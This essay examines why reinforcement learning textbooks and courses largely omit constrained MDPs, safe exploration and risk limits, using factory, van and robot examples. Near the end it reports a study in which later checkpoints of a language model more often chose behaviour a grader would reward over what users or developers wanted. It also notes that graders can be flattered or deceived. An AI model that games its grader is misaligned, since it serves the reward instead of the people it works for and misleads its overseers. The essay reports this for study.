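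Penalties can fail even if the owner refuses to randomise. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives an example in which no penalty coefficient leads to the constrained optimum. The factory would have the same problem if it had a medium speed that earned 7 and broke down with probability 0.10. Medium would be the best single speed within the limit, but it beats slow only if the penalty is below 20 and beats fast only if the penalty is above 30, so no penalty would make it the best choice. The designer could add a bonus for running at medium speed, but would first have to work out that medium was the best speed within the limit.

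*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies a penalty only to the amount by which the policy's expected total exceeds the limit. For the factory, any charge above 26.67 per excess breakdown makes the one-third mixture the best policy. Fast running incurs no charge up to the limit, and beyond it the charge exceeds what fast running earns. But because this charge depends on the breakdown rate of the whole policy, it isn't a reward for what happens on one step and doesn't support the reward hypothesis.

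In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) take a large penalty to its limit. Their agent compares policies first by the probability of safety and uses reward only to break ties. This ranking violates continuity but satisfies independence, so some deterministic policy is still best from every starting state. The factory would always run slow, or switch off if it could, however much output it lost. Exact ties in safety are rare in a noisy system, so the reward would seldom affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such strict priorities suit only goals that nobody would trade off, and that such goals may be less common in practice.

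### What would settle the question

The answer for a limit on an average is settled, but it would help to know how much a designer loses by using a penalty anyway. With the best penalty that keeps the factory within the limit, the owner earns 6 instead of 7.33, a loss of 18%. The loss may be far smaller in a large problem with one constraint, where the best policy hardly needs to randomise. Skalse and Abate suggest looking for a bound on the worst-case loss. If the loss were small for most practical problems, the reward hypothesis would be a reasonable approximation to teach.

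Two questions to the people who set a limit would show which kind of goal they have. Would they relax the limit if the benefits of exceeding it were large enough? Would they accept an option that exceeds the limit if it were used only some of the time, and a safer option kept the average within the limit? Someone willing to trade the limit against other benefits should say yes to the first question, and a single reward can express their goal. Someone who says no to the first and yes to the second wants a limit on an average, which needs a constrained MDP. Someone who says no to both probably wants a hard constraint. Records of how regulators and companies have changed their limits might be better evidence than a survey, since people may not know how they would answer until they face a real case.

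Even good evidence of this kind wouldn't show what people ought to want. Many utility theorists treat the axioms as standards of rationality, so they would tell the factory's owner to change her mind. Bowling and colleagues add that people can have rational goals even if their behaviour falls short of them. But *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must exclude goals whose parts can't be compared or measured on a common scale.

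Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, think living things have goals of this sort. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget", which they treat as a constrained MDP that no single reward can represent. The example is less clear than they suggest. If the animal needs food only to survive, then starving and being eaten both lower its chance of survival, which a single reward can represent as an expected value. The budget is a separate constraint only if the animal, or whoever designs a robot to copy it, wants the food for some other reason and refuses to trade it against risk at any exchange rate.

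## Why constraints stayed outside the core chapters

The authors say little in print about why they left constraints out of the core chapters, so any explanation has to rest mostly on dates, page counts and the mathematics itself. Sutton and Barto could have cited the reward hypothesis, since a separate limit is redundant if one reward can express every goal, but they don't give that as their reason. It also doesn't fit the other authors, because Puterman covers constraints late in his book and Szepesvári regards constrained problems as genuinely different.

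### Bellman's principle and shared limits

A first course on MDPs builds almost everything on the Bellman equation. The equation works because an optimal policy is also optimal from every state it reaches, which is Bellman's principle of optimality. The planner can therefore choose an action in one state without considering what would have happened in another. When a constraint limits an average, the planner can no longer choose actions separately in this way.

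Suppose a coin toss each morning sends a delivery van to the city or to the countryside. Driving slowly is safe in both places. Driving fast in the city earns an extra 8 but causes an accident with probability 0.20. Driving fast in the countryside earns an extra 6 but causes an accident with probability 0.10. The company allows an average of 0.10 accidents a day.

Driving fast in both places would cause an average of 0.15 accidents, which is over the limit of 0.10. Driving fast only in the city causes exactly 0.10 and earns an extra 4 a day on average, while driving fast only in the countryside earns an extra 3. Without randomising, the best plan is to drive fast in the city and slowly in the countryside, but the driver should go slowly in the countryside only because city driving uses up the whole accident allowance. A planner who looked at the countryside alone, with the same limit, would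 tell the driver to go fast there.

According to Feinberg and Shwartz in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, most work on MDPs until the early 1980s centred on optimality equations like Bellman's and methods for solving them. Those methods need a single suitable objective, and planners usually can't apply them directly when maximising one quantity under limits on others. Feinberg and Shwartz consider linear and convex programming more natural for such problems. They add that over the next two decades most research went into difficult problems where dynamic programming doesn't work "in its direct form", and that a significant part of it dealt with several criteria.

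The dates suggest that reinforcement learning inherited the older half of the theory. Sutton and Barto credit Chris Watkins with fully combining dynamic programming and online learning in 1989. By then, operations researchers were already moving on to problems that the Bellman equation doesn't fit. Feinberg and Shwartz do mention recent work in which the dynamic programming principle still mattered. One of their examples is a chapter by Benjamin Van Roy on neuro-dynamic programming, which is Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis's name for combining dynamic programming with neural networks.

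That is an inference about a whole field, and the words "in its direct form" weaken it as an excuse for a textbook. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gets the recursion back by adding a budget b to the state, much like the fuel gauge in Bertsekas's truck problem. The difference is that the planner also chooses a budget b_{s′} for every state that might come next, subject to

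c(s, a) + Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) b_{s′} ≤ b,

where c(s, a) is the expected harm on the current step. For the van, the planner gives the city a budget of 0.20 and the countryside a budget of 0, because ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. Each place then has its own limit, and the planner can solve it separately. The new difficulty is finding the best way to divide the budget.

### Which constrained problems are hard

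The van's planner has only four deterministic plans to compare when there are two places to visit, but about 10¹⁵ when there are 50. Choosing where to use the allowance is a version of the NP-hard knapsack problem, in which a hiker packs the most valuable items under a weight limit. If the driver may randomise, the problem becomes easy. With two places, the best plan is to go fast on every countryside day and on half of city days, which uses the whole allowance and earns 5. With 50, the planner could rank the places by earnings per expected accident and work down the list.

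Eugene Feinberg proved the best-known result on deterministic policies in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000). A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, and deciding whether a map has one is an NP-complete problem. Feinberg showed that this problem is a special case of finding the best deterministic policy under constraints.

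*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a short version of the proof. Each town becomes a state and each road out of it an action. The traveller earns 1 on every departure from home and nothing otherwise. A deterministic policy always leaves a town by the same road, so a traveller who gets home after m steps repeats the same trip for ever. The discounted total is

1 + γ^m + γ^{2m} + … = 1/(1 − γ^m).

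Suppose there are four towns and γ = ½. A two-step trip gives a total of 4/3, a three-step trip 8/7 and a four-step trip 16/15, while a traveller who never returns gets 1. Two constraints, one requiring at least 16/15 and the other at most 16/15, allow only four-step trips. Such a trip must visit all four towns, because a traveller who reached another town twice before getting home would repeat the same loop forever. So a fast way to check whether some deterministic policy meets two limits would also quickly determine whether a map has a Hamiltonian cycle.

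Again, randomising removes the difficulty. The traveller can go to a neighbouring town, then return home with probability ¼ or otherwise shuttle between the other two towns for ever. This policy also has an expected total of 16/15, without a round trip of all four towns.

With limits on variance, by contrast, randomising doesn't help in the hard cases. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, prove this with a simple game. Half the time, the game ends immediately with a total of 0. Otherwise the player goes through a list of positive whole numbers and must either gain or lose each one. The total has zero variance only if every long game also ends on 0, so the player must split the list into gains and losses with equal sums. The list 3, 5, 6, 8 can be split this way, since 3 + 8 = 5 + 6, but the list 3, 5, 6, 10 can't. No known method can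 efficiently decide whether such a split exists for every long list.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give algorithms that work well when the rewards are small whole numbers and the policy can depend on the running total. If the policy can depend only on the time and the current state, the problem stays NP-hard even with small numbers. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described the literature as lacking an efficient approach to optimizing the mean and variance of the total reward over a fixed number of periods.

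The table shows how much the difficulty depends on the kind of limit, for a planner who knows every probability.

| Limit | Policies that may randomise | Deterministic policies only |
|---|---|---|
| On an expected total | Efficient, by linear programming | NP-hard |
| On the chance that a total exceeds a budget | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| On a total in every run | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| On the variance of a total | NP-hard | NP-hard |

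The problem in the third row becomes hard when the planner has to keep track of a huge number of possible totals. Bertsekas's truck problem also had a limit on every trip, but it was easy to solve because the truck's fuel came in a few whole units.

McMahan's algorithm deals with this by rounding budgets up to multiples of a small unit, so it never discards a plan that meets the limit. The policy it returns has an expected reward at least as high as that of the best permitted policy, and exceeds the budget by at most ε, which the designer chooses. For a fixed number of constraints, the running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This was the first polynomial-time algorithm with any guarantee for limits on the chance of exceeding a budget, a problem researchers had introduced more than a decade earlier.

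McMahan's guarantee is close to the best possible. Meeting the budget exactly is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm must allow some excess unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy within ε of the limits is NP-hard. The algorithm would also be hard to use as a classroom exercise. With one constraint, its bound on running time grows with the seventh power of the number of periods and the sixth power of the number of states. For ten periods and ten states, these factors alone multiply to 10¹³, and the bound also depends on the number of actions and the accuracy.

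The dates only weakly support hardness as a possible reason for keeping limits on variance or on the chance of a large total out of a first course. Puterman's book and Sutton and Barto's first edition both came out before Feinberg's proof, and Szepesvári's book came out a year before Mannor and Tsitsiklis's. Authors may have sensed the difficulty before anyone proved it, but their stated reasons show no sign of this.

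Sutton and Barto's last chapter includes the aim of keeping the probability of harm acceptably low, and hardness also doesn't justify leaving that aim out. If the harm is a single event such as a crash, its probability equals the expected number of first crashes, which a linear program can limit. The problem is hard when harm accumulates, as with a radiation dose, and the limit is on the probability that the total exceeds a safe amount.

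### What a safe learner has to know beforehand

A learner that doesn't know the probabilities faces a problem that no amount of computing can solve. Suppose it must press one of two buttons, one of which causes serious harm, and it can't tell which. If it presses the left button with probability p, the chance of harm is p if the left button is harmful and 1 − p if the right one is. At least one of these is ½ or more, so no algorithm can guarantee a chance of harm below ½ before the learner has observed anything.

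Now suppose the left button is known to be safe and earns 6 a period. The right button earns 10, but it is either harmless or certain to cause harm on the first press, and the only way to find out is to press it. While the learner sticks to the left button, its observations are the same in both cases, so its chance of ever trying the right button must also be the same. If the designer accepts at most a 1% chance of harm, the learner must stay with the left button forever on at least 99% of runs. This holds even if the right button is harmless, in which case the learner earns 4 less than it could in every period of those runs.

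More prior knowledge allows more exploration. If the designer knows that pressing the right button causes harm at most once in 1,000 times, the learner can press it ten times and keep the total risk just under 1%. It would learn a fair amount about the earnings from those ten presses, but almost nothing about the harm.

Algorithms with strict guarantees during learning therefore need an assumption that somebody else has to supply. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) lists several from earlier work. Some researchers assume that the learner knows a safe action in every state. Others assume that it knows a safe policy and exactly how much harm that policy causes, or that the safety function is regular enough for the learner to extend what it sees in one place to others.

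Learning a good constrained policy is much easier if the learner may break the limit along the way. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε the permitted error. Apart from constants and logarithms, Liu and colleagues' algorithm needs

SAH³/ε² episodes if the final policy may exceed the limit by ε, and

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes if it may not exceed the limit at all.

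The first figure matches the best possible for a problem without constraints. The second is H²/ζ² times the first, where ζ, the Slater constant, is the amount by which the safest policy stays below the limit. For the factory's machine over ten periods (H = 10), the limit is 1 breakdown and always running slow causes 0.5, so ζ = 0.5 and the ratio is 400. If the owner cut the limit to 0.6, ζ would fall to 0.1 and the ratio would rise to 10,000.

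Part of that extra difficulty is unavoidable. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022), which Szepesvári co-wrote, proves that in discounted problems, learning under a strict limit requires more samples, and that the number grows as the safest policy gets closer to the limit. This is true even if the learner has a simulator that it can start from any state.

None of these figures guarantees safety during learning. Liu and colleagues add up the amounts by which episodes exceed or fall below the limit, so safe episodes can cancel out unsafe ones. For example, if five fast episodes at the factory are each 1 breakdown over the limit on average, and ten slow ones are each 0.5 under it, the total violation is zero.

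The need for prior knowledge is a good explanation for why textbooks, especially Sutton and Barto's, contain no general safe exploration algorithm. Sutton and Barto describe reinforcement learning as distinctive because the agent learns from direct interaction, without complete models or a teacher's examples. But they also say that prior information can be critical for efficient learning, and in section 17.1 they suggest giving a driverless car a built-in reflex to stop whenever it predicts a collision. The designer supplies the reflex, but the car has to learn to predict collisions, which requires examples of them from somewhere.

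But the two-button argument needs only elementary probability. An author could put it in a first chapter on exploration to show students why safety needs prior knowledge. So the lack of a general solution doesn't explain why the core chapters leave the problem out.

### Games and simulators

Mistakes during training matter less when they can't damage anything real. Five of the eight case studies in Sutton and Barto's applications chapter are games: backgammon, checkers, *Jeopardy!*, Atari video games and Go. The learning machines in their history of the field were mostly harmless too. For example, Claude Shannon's 1952 mechanical mouse, which found its way through a maze by trial and error, could do little harm beyond bumping into a wall.

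Sutton and Barto say that most applications in 2018 learned their policies from simulated experience. Simulators are safer, but they also supply almost unlimited data, usually at lower cost and much faster than real time, so researchers would have used them even if real mistakes had been harmless. A plausible inference is that people who rarely faced real consequences from a learner's mistakes felt little need to teach students how to avoid them.

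The use of simulators doesn't explain why the core chapters leave out limits on the final policy. A program that learns to run a chemical plant in simulation still has to keep the real plant below its maximum pressure. Bertsekas relies on simulation too, yet his first chapter includes hard limits on controls.

### The authors' interests and limited space

Sutton and Barto's preface is the most direct evidence about why any topic is in or out of their book. In it they state their interest in model-free methods that need little computation, and apologise for leaving out so much of the field. They don't mention constraints, but the main exact method for constrained MDPs is linear programming, which needs a complete model. In chapter 4 they say that linear programming becomes impractical with about a hundredth as many states as dynamic programming can handle. Given their interest, they had little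 reason to teach linear programming, and without it they had no easy way to introduce constraints.

Lack of space is a less convincing explanation for the second edition of Sutton and Barto's book, which has 80 pages on psychology and neuroscience but only one sentence that lists constraints. They had room and used it for what interested them. Lack of space is more plausible for Szepesvári's short book, which has no long chapters on neighbouring fields.

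Sutton and Barto's interest in maximising goes back to Harry Klopf, whose ideas started their work together in the late 1970s and to whom they dedicated both editions. Klopf thought researchers gave too much importance to equilibrium-seeking processes such as homeostasis, by which a body keeps its temperature and other quantities steady. He argued that systems that try to maximise something are qualitatively different and are the key to intelligence. In the preface to the first edition, Sutton and Barto describe their central idea as a learning system that "wants something" and adapts to maximise a special signal.

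Klopf's view may have made constraints seem to belong to another field, because a limit on temperature or pressure is more like the processes he thought overrated than the ones he wanted to study. But his view doesn't rule out constrained MDPs, which still involve maximising a reward, and nothing in the prefaces shows that Sutton and Barto connected his view to constraints.

### Separate research communities

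Sutton and Barto report that researchers were slow to connect dynamic programming with learning. They aren't sure why, but think the main cause was probably "the separation between the disciplines involved and their different goals". They were writing about dynamic programming as a whole, but it seems reasonable to infer that the remark also applies to constraints, since constrained MDPs developed in operations research while reinforcement learning researchers were still absorbing the basic theory.

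The textbooks fit this pattern. Puterman's linear programs come from operations research and Bertsekas's control sets from control engineering, while Sutton and Barto started from animal learning and artificial intelligence. The long reference list in their second edition omits Eitan Altman's monograph on constrained MDPs, published 19 years earlier.

Contact between the fields helped prompt Szepesvári's blog post on constrained MDPs. He wrote it after Feinberg, whom he calls a pioneer of the subject, visited his department in Alberta, and he also mentions growing interest among reinforcement learning researchers. Most of the theorems he explains come from Altman's book and Feinberg's 2000 paper, so they were available when he wrote his own book in 2010.

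However, Sutton and Barto may have known about constrained models despite this separation. They recommend the books of Puterman and Bertsekas as excellent treatments of dynamic programming, and at least one of those books has a section on constrained models. They adopted the Bellman equation from that literature but not the constraints.

### Why difficulty isn't enough

Limits on expected totals are the strongest evidence against the idea that constraints were left out of the core chapters because they are difficult. Puterman covers these limits in about four pages. They require randomising, but *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if at least one policy meets the limits, some optimal policy randomises only for an initial period and follows a fixed deterministic rule from then on.

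Exponential utility is a similar case for risk. Mannor and Tsitsiklis, citing work from 1987, point out that it satisfies a modified Bellman equation and needs no running total of rewards. It fits the template of a first course almost perfectly, but Bertsekas covers it only in an exercise.

Sutton and Barto cover difficult topics that interest them. They give 30 pages to learning about one policy from another policy's behaviour when the values are only approximate, a combination that can make estimates grow without bound. They mark that chapter as more difficult and place it just after the core. So difficulty can explain why they would put a topic in a later chapter, but not why they would give it only one sentence.

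The best explanation depends on the topic. Prior knowledge and cheap simulators explain the absence of safe exploration fairly well, and hardness may explain some of the missing material on variance and the chance of large totals. For limits on expected totals, the authors' interests and home disciplines are more convincing explanations, but the two are hard to tell apart because people trained in a field tend to share its interests.

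Each explanation implies something else that a historian of the field could check.

| Explanation | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| Constraints don't fit the Bellman equation | Courses that teach linear programming usually add constraints, whatever their field |
| The problems are too hard | Authors include limits on expected totals but leave out variance and limits on chance |
| Safe learning needs prior knowledge | Books that assume a model or a safe controller cover safe exploration early |
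| Simulators made mistakes cheap | Courses for people who train on physical equipment cover safe exploration early |
| Authors' interests and limited space | The authors also leave constraints out of their lectures, where pages don't matter |
| Separate communities | Early reinforcement learning papers rarely cite Derman or Altman, even when they deal with limits |

The evidence on the first row is mixed so far. Some lecturers add constraints to the discounted linear program, but Puterman's section on that program has no heading for them. Drafts, reviewers' comments and letters would be better evidence than any of these patterns, since they could show whether an author considered a section on constraints and why they dropped it. If no one planned such a section, the authors' interests or their distance from operations research would be more likely explanations than lack of space.

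## What a student taught only from these books learns

A one-semester course that covers only the ten core chapters of Sutton and Barto's book ends at page 256, and the sections on reward design and safety begin at page 469. In their preface, Sutton and Barto say teachers can add later chapters, other books or papers "according to taste". For a broader course on machine learning or artificial intelligence, they suggest chapter 1, the start of chapter 2, chapter 3, and a selection from the rest. They call chapter 6 the most important for the subject.

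Students on either plan read the reward hypothesis in chapter 3, and most will probably read the cliff walking example in chapter 6. Those few pages will be all that many of them read about safety in the book.

### What courses assign

*CMPUT 365* (2026), an introductory course at Sutton's university, the University of Alberta, schedules readings from chapters 2–6, 8–10 and 13. These readings total about 167 pages and include the reward hypothesis and cliff walking, but nothing from chapter 17. Including sections 17.4 to 17.6 would add at most 12 pages, or about 7%.

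The Alberta students read chapter 13, on policy gradient methods, and write an actor-critic program for their last assignment. So they finish the course with most of the parts of Szepesvári's method for constrained problems, though the schedule does not include this connection.

Much of the course material comes from Alberta's online courses, which have a far larger audience. Coursera's *Reinforcement Learning Specialization* had 68,363 people enrolled. In the first of its four courses, *Fundamentals of Reinforcement Learning*, students describe three MDPs of their own and mark each other's work. They also get a discussion prompt, "Is the reward hypothesis sufficient?", with a suggested time of ten minutes. Nothing in the module list would help a student argue that it isn't.

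The last of the four is Coursera's *A Complete Reinforcement Learning System (Capstone)*. Students turn a written description of a problem into an MDP, choose among three algorithms, build the agent and study how one setting affects its performance. No module is about constraints or safety.

Stanford's general reinforcement learning course, CS234, has no official textbook, according to the university's *Course Description & Logistics*. In early 2026, its draft schedule had 15 lectures. Three were about exploration. One, titled "Alignment, Impacts", came in the final week, after both the midterm and the quiz.

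Another Stanford course, MS&E 235A, is closer to Puterman. Van Roy and Zhu (2025), in *Course Information*, recommend his book and Bertsekas's for further study and list three objectives: total, discounted and average reward. Van Roy (2025), in *Linear Programming*, derives the linear program over state-action frequencies but stops before adding a constraint. So a lecturer can teach the linear programming method in full without going on to constraints.

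Van Roy's own example shows how little was missing. A process earns 1 in every period it spends in state 1 and nothing in state 2. The action "stay" keeps it where it is 90% of the time, and "move" takes it to the other state 90% of the time. The best policy stays in state 1 and moves from state 2. In the long run it spends 90% of periods in state 1 and uses "move" in the other 10%. Suppose that moving wears out a motor, and the owner allows it in only 5% of periods. That adds one row to the program:

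x(1, move) + x(2, move) ≤ 0.05.

The best policy now moves from state 2 with probability 1/6, and the process spends 70% of periods in state 1.

Bertsekas's students at Arizona State University had the opposite experience from Alberta's, since they could learn to keep a system within its limits without ever reading a warning about badly chosen rewards. His 2025 course reached predictive control by the fourth lecture. In the course description, he listed Sutton and Barto's book as supplementary and wrote that he would not directly use material from it. A research project or term paper counted for 70% of the grade, so students interested in safety could pursue it there.

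Some courses use even less of *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* than Sutton and Barto recommend. *CSC415* (2026), at the University of Toronto Mississauga, requires the book but describes it as best for the first three weeks.

### Where each book covers each topic

The table covers Sutton and Barto's 2018 edition, Puterman's 1994 book, Szepesvári's 2010 book and, for Bertsekas, both volume I of *Dynamic Programming and Optimal Control* and the 2025 textbook. "Absent" means the book may mention the topic in passing but has no section, exercise or worked example on it.

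| Topic | Sutton and Barto | Puterman | Bertsekas | Szepesvári |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on expected totals | Absent | Later section | Absent | Absent |
| Hard constraints | Core as action sets; later section for safety | Core, as action sets | Core | Core, as action sets |
| Risk | Later section | Later section | Exercise | Absent |
| Safe exploration | Later section | Absent | Absent | Absent |
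| Misdesigned rewards | Core and later section | Absent | Absent | Absent |

A student who read only the four core parts would learn how to forbid an action and would read a warning about rewards, but would not see a limit on an average or a measure of risk. Only Sutton and Barto cover safe exploration, and they give no algorithm for it.

### A robot that may fall on 1% of trips

Suppose a robot delivers parcels around a building. Its maker supplies a slow gait, with which the robot falls on 0.2% of trips. The owner wants the robot to learn a faster gait but will accept falls on at most 1% of trips, including those made during learning.

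A reader of Sutton and Barto's core chapters would probably give the robot +1 for each delivery, subtract a penalty for each fall, and train it with Sarsa. The robot's random actions would cause some falls whatever the penalty. Suppose a trip takes 100 decisions, the robot picks at random on 10% of them, and one random choice in 200 makes it fall. It will then fall on about 5% of trips, even if all its other choices are safe. Cutting the random choices to 2% would bring the rate just under the limit, but the reader would have to know the one-in-200 figure to choose that percentage, and the robot can learn the figure only by falling.

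A student who had reached chapter 17 would train the robot in a simulator first. That would help a lot, but the robot would still do the last part of its learning on real floors.

A reader of Puterman would write a linear program with a row for falls. If the fast gait falls on 5% of trips, the solution is to use it on one trip in six, because

⅚ × 0.2% + ⅙ × 5% = 1%.

The reader does not know how to get the 5% figure. Estimating it with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 trips at the fast gait, and the robot would fall on about 24 of them. If those were its first 475 trips, the limit would allow fewer than five falls.

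A reader of Bertsekas would start with the maker's gait and plan a few steps ahead, keeping only movements that hold the robot's tilt within a safe range under all modeled floor conditions. This protects the robot from its first step, provided the model includes every condition the floor could present. If a wet patch could tip the robot over at any speed, no movement would qualify and the robot would have to stay at home. The method cannot use an allowance of 1%.

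Gros's lectures at a PhD school in Freiburg in autumn 2025 take this approach further. His controller predicts the next state and surrounds the prediction with a set of possible errors. It plans to stay safe for every error in the set. Each learning step adjusts the controller to perform better, but only in ways that keep every outcome observed so far inside the set.

Gros also changes how the controller explores, so that the robot tries new movements without leaving the permitted range. Suppose the controller chooses a push u between −1 and 1, and the cost is (u − 1)², so the best push is 1. Adding a random 0.3 to the push would give 1.3 and break the limit. Gros instead subtracts du from the cost, where d is a random number. With d = −0.6, the best push becomes 0.7. With d = 0.6, it would be 1.3, but the limit still applies, so the controller stays at 1. Gros points out that no amount of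 data can make it certain that the error set is large enough, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

A reader of Szepesvári's 2010 book would keep upper and lower bounds on how well each gait performs. Choosing optimistically would favour the fast gait, about which little is known, but preventing falls requires caution about uncertain gaits. The robot needs these same bounds to choose cautiously.

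In fact, a reader of all the books could put together a workable answer. The robot uses the maker's gait by default, as in Bertsekas's rollout, and mixes in the fast gait, as in Puterman's program. It starts by assuming the worst, that the fast gait always falls. Even then it can use the fast gait on one trip in 125, because

(124/125) × 0.2% + (1/125) × 100% ≈ 0.998%.

After 2,500 trips, the robot will have tried the fast gait 20 times. If it never fell, the 95% upper confidence bound on the fast gait's fall rate is about 14%, since a gait with a higher rate would get through 20 trips without a fall less than 5% of the time. The robot can then use the fast gait on one trip in 18 and still keep its expected fall rate below 1%. More good results would let it raise the share again. Repeated checks would require wider bounds, because each check is another chance to be wrong.

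The two-button problem had no such solution because one harmful press could use up the whole allowance, whereas here every safe trip adds a little to the allowance. The method also depends on the robot getting up again after a fall. If a fall could injure somebody, an owner would be unlikely to accept a fall on one trip in 100, and the robot would again need a model or a simulator.

It also depends on the 0.2% fall rate. To be 95% confident that the maker's gait leads to falls no more often than that, someone has to watch about 1,500 trips with no falls. A textbook could tell the student to ask for a record of those trips.

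### What students report

There seems to be no published study of what students know about safety after courses like these. The nearest evidence is student reviews, which are weak because they measure satisfaction. Coursera's page for the first Alberta course shows an average rating of 4.8 out of 5 from 2,901 reviews. The three reviews displayed praise the presentation, the balance between theory and examples, and the book. One also reports that the work took longer than estimated and asks for more examples on grids. None mentions constraints or safety, but a student who had never heard of a constrained MDP would be unlikely to complain about its absence.

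The robot task would make a reasonable test. Teachers could set it before and after a course and check whether students notice that the limit applies during learning, and whether they ask what is already known about the maker's gait. Good students might work out the answer without the extra lecture on constraints, so teachers could compare a course that includes it with one that doesn't to see whether it makes a difference.

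### Learning about constraints later

One defence of the books is that people who need constraints learn about them afterwards, and some clearly do. In early 2025, the University of Waterloo's CS885 had a module on constrained reinforcement learning in its fifth week, and a student presented a paper on risk measures in finance later in the term. The reading list has chapters from Sutton and Barto, Szepesvári and Puterman for MDPs and value iteration, but only a benchmark paper and a survey for constraints, so a determined teacher can teach constraints without a textbook chapter on them.

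Other courses are less certain to cover safety. UMass' *COMPSCI 687* (2025) includes the safety of reinforcement learning algorithms among the special topics it may cover. Gros taught doctoral students, who had already chosen the field.

This defence works for specialists, and other subjects are taught the same way. An introductory statistics course, for example, leaves out plenty that a medical statistician must know. The defence is much weaker for students who stop after one course and start building things. According to Coursera's description of the first Alberta course, its graduates will be able to start using reinforcement learning "for real problems, where you have or can specify the MDP". The factory owner in the earlier examples can specify the MDP completely, but a graduate of that course could write down every probability, set a penalty for breakdowns, and never find out that a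 better policy exists.

### Rewards that go wrong

The topic the books leave out may also be less urgent than badly chosen rewards. Sutton and Barto warn about those in their core chapters, with the chess program as their example, and anyone who takes the Alberta course reads that page.

Even experts can easily make this mistake. Van Roy's linear programming notes describe a version of Tetris in which the game ends when the wall of bricks rises above 20 rows. The natural reward is a point for each completed row. Van Roy and Vivek Farias got better results from a reward based on the height of the wall, with −20/(1 − γ) for losing. With γ = 0.9 that is −200, the discounted total of receiving −20 in every period forever. Height was evidently meant to count against the player, but the notes leave out the minus sign, which makes it a reward. A student who programmed it as printed would train a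 player to keep the wall as high as possible without losing.

Højmark and colleagues found a related problem in language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader would reward.

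A student who remembered the chess program would understand this result quickly. The same chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, is less helpful when it places the calculation of the reward outside the agent, on the grounds that the calculation defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. That definition is sensible for a board game, but a grader outside the agent in this sense can still be flattered or deceived, so the agent can raise its reward without changing the calculation.

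Some newer teaching gives reward design more attention. Coursera hosts a specialisation from the University of Colorado Boulder, updated in July 2026, whose listed outcomes include designing and assessing rewards that match the intended goal. Assignments in Stanford's CS234 cover the basics of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers replace a hand-written reward.

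A student who knows about bad rewards still needs to learn about constraints, because language model training now uses both ideas. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), one of the papers that students presented at Waterloo, describes a method that learns separate scores for how helpful and how harmful an answer is. The method then trains the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping expected harm below a limit, adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during training.

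This is a constrained MDP, though it isn't called one. A reader of Sutton and Barto's core chapters would see why the designers worried about the reward, but might wonder why they didn't simply subtract the harm score from the helpfulness score. A reader of Puterman's section 8.9 would recognise the limit and know that a model can meet it on average while still giving some people very harmful answers.
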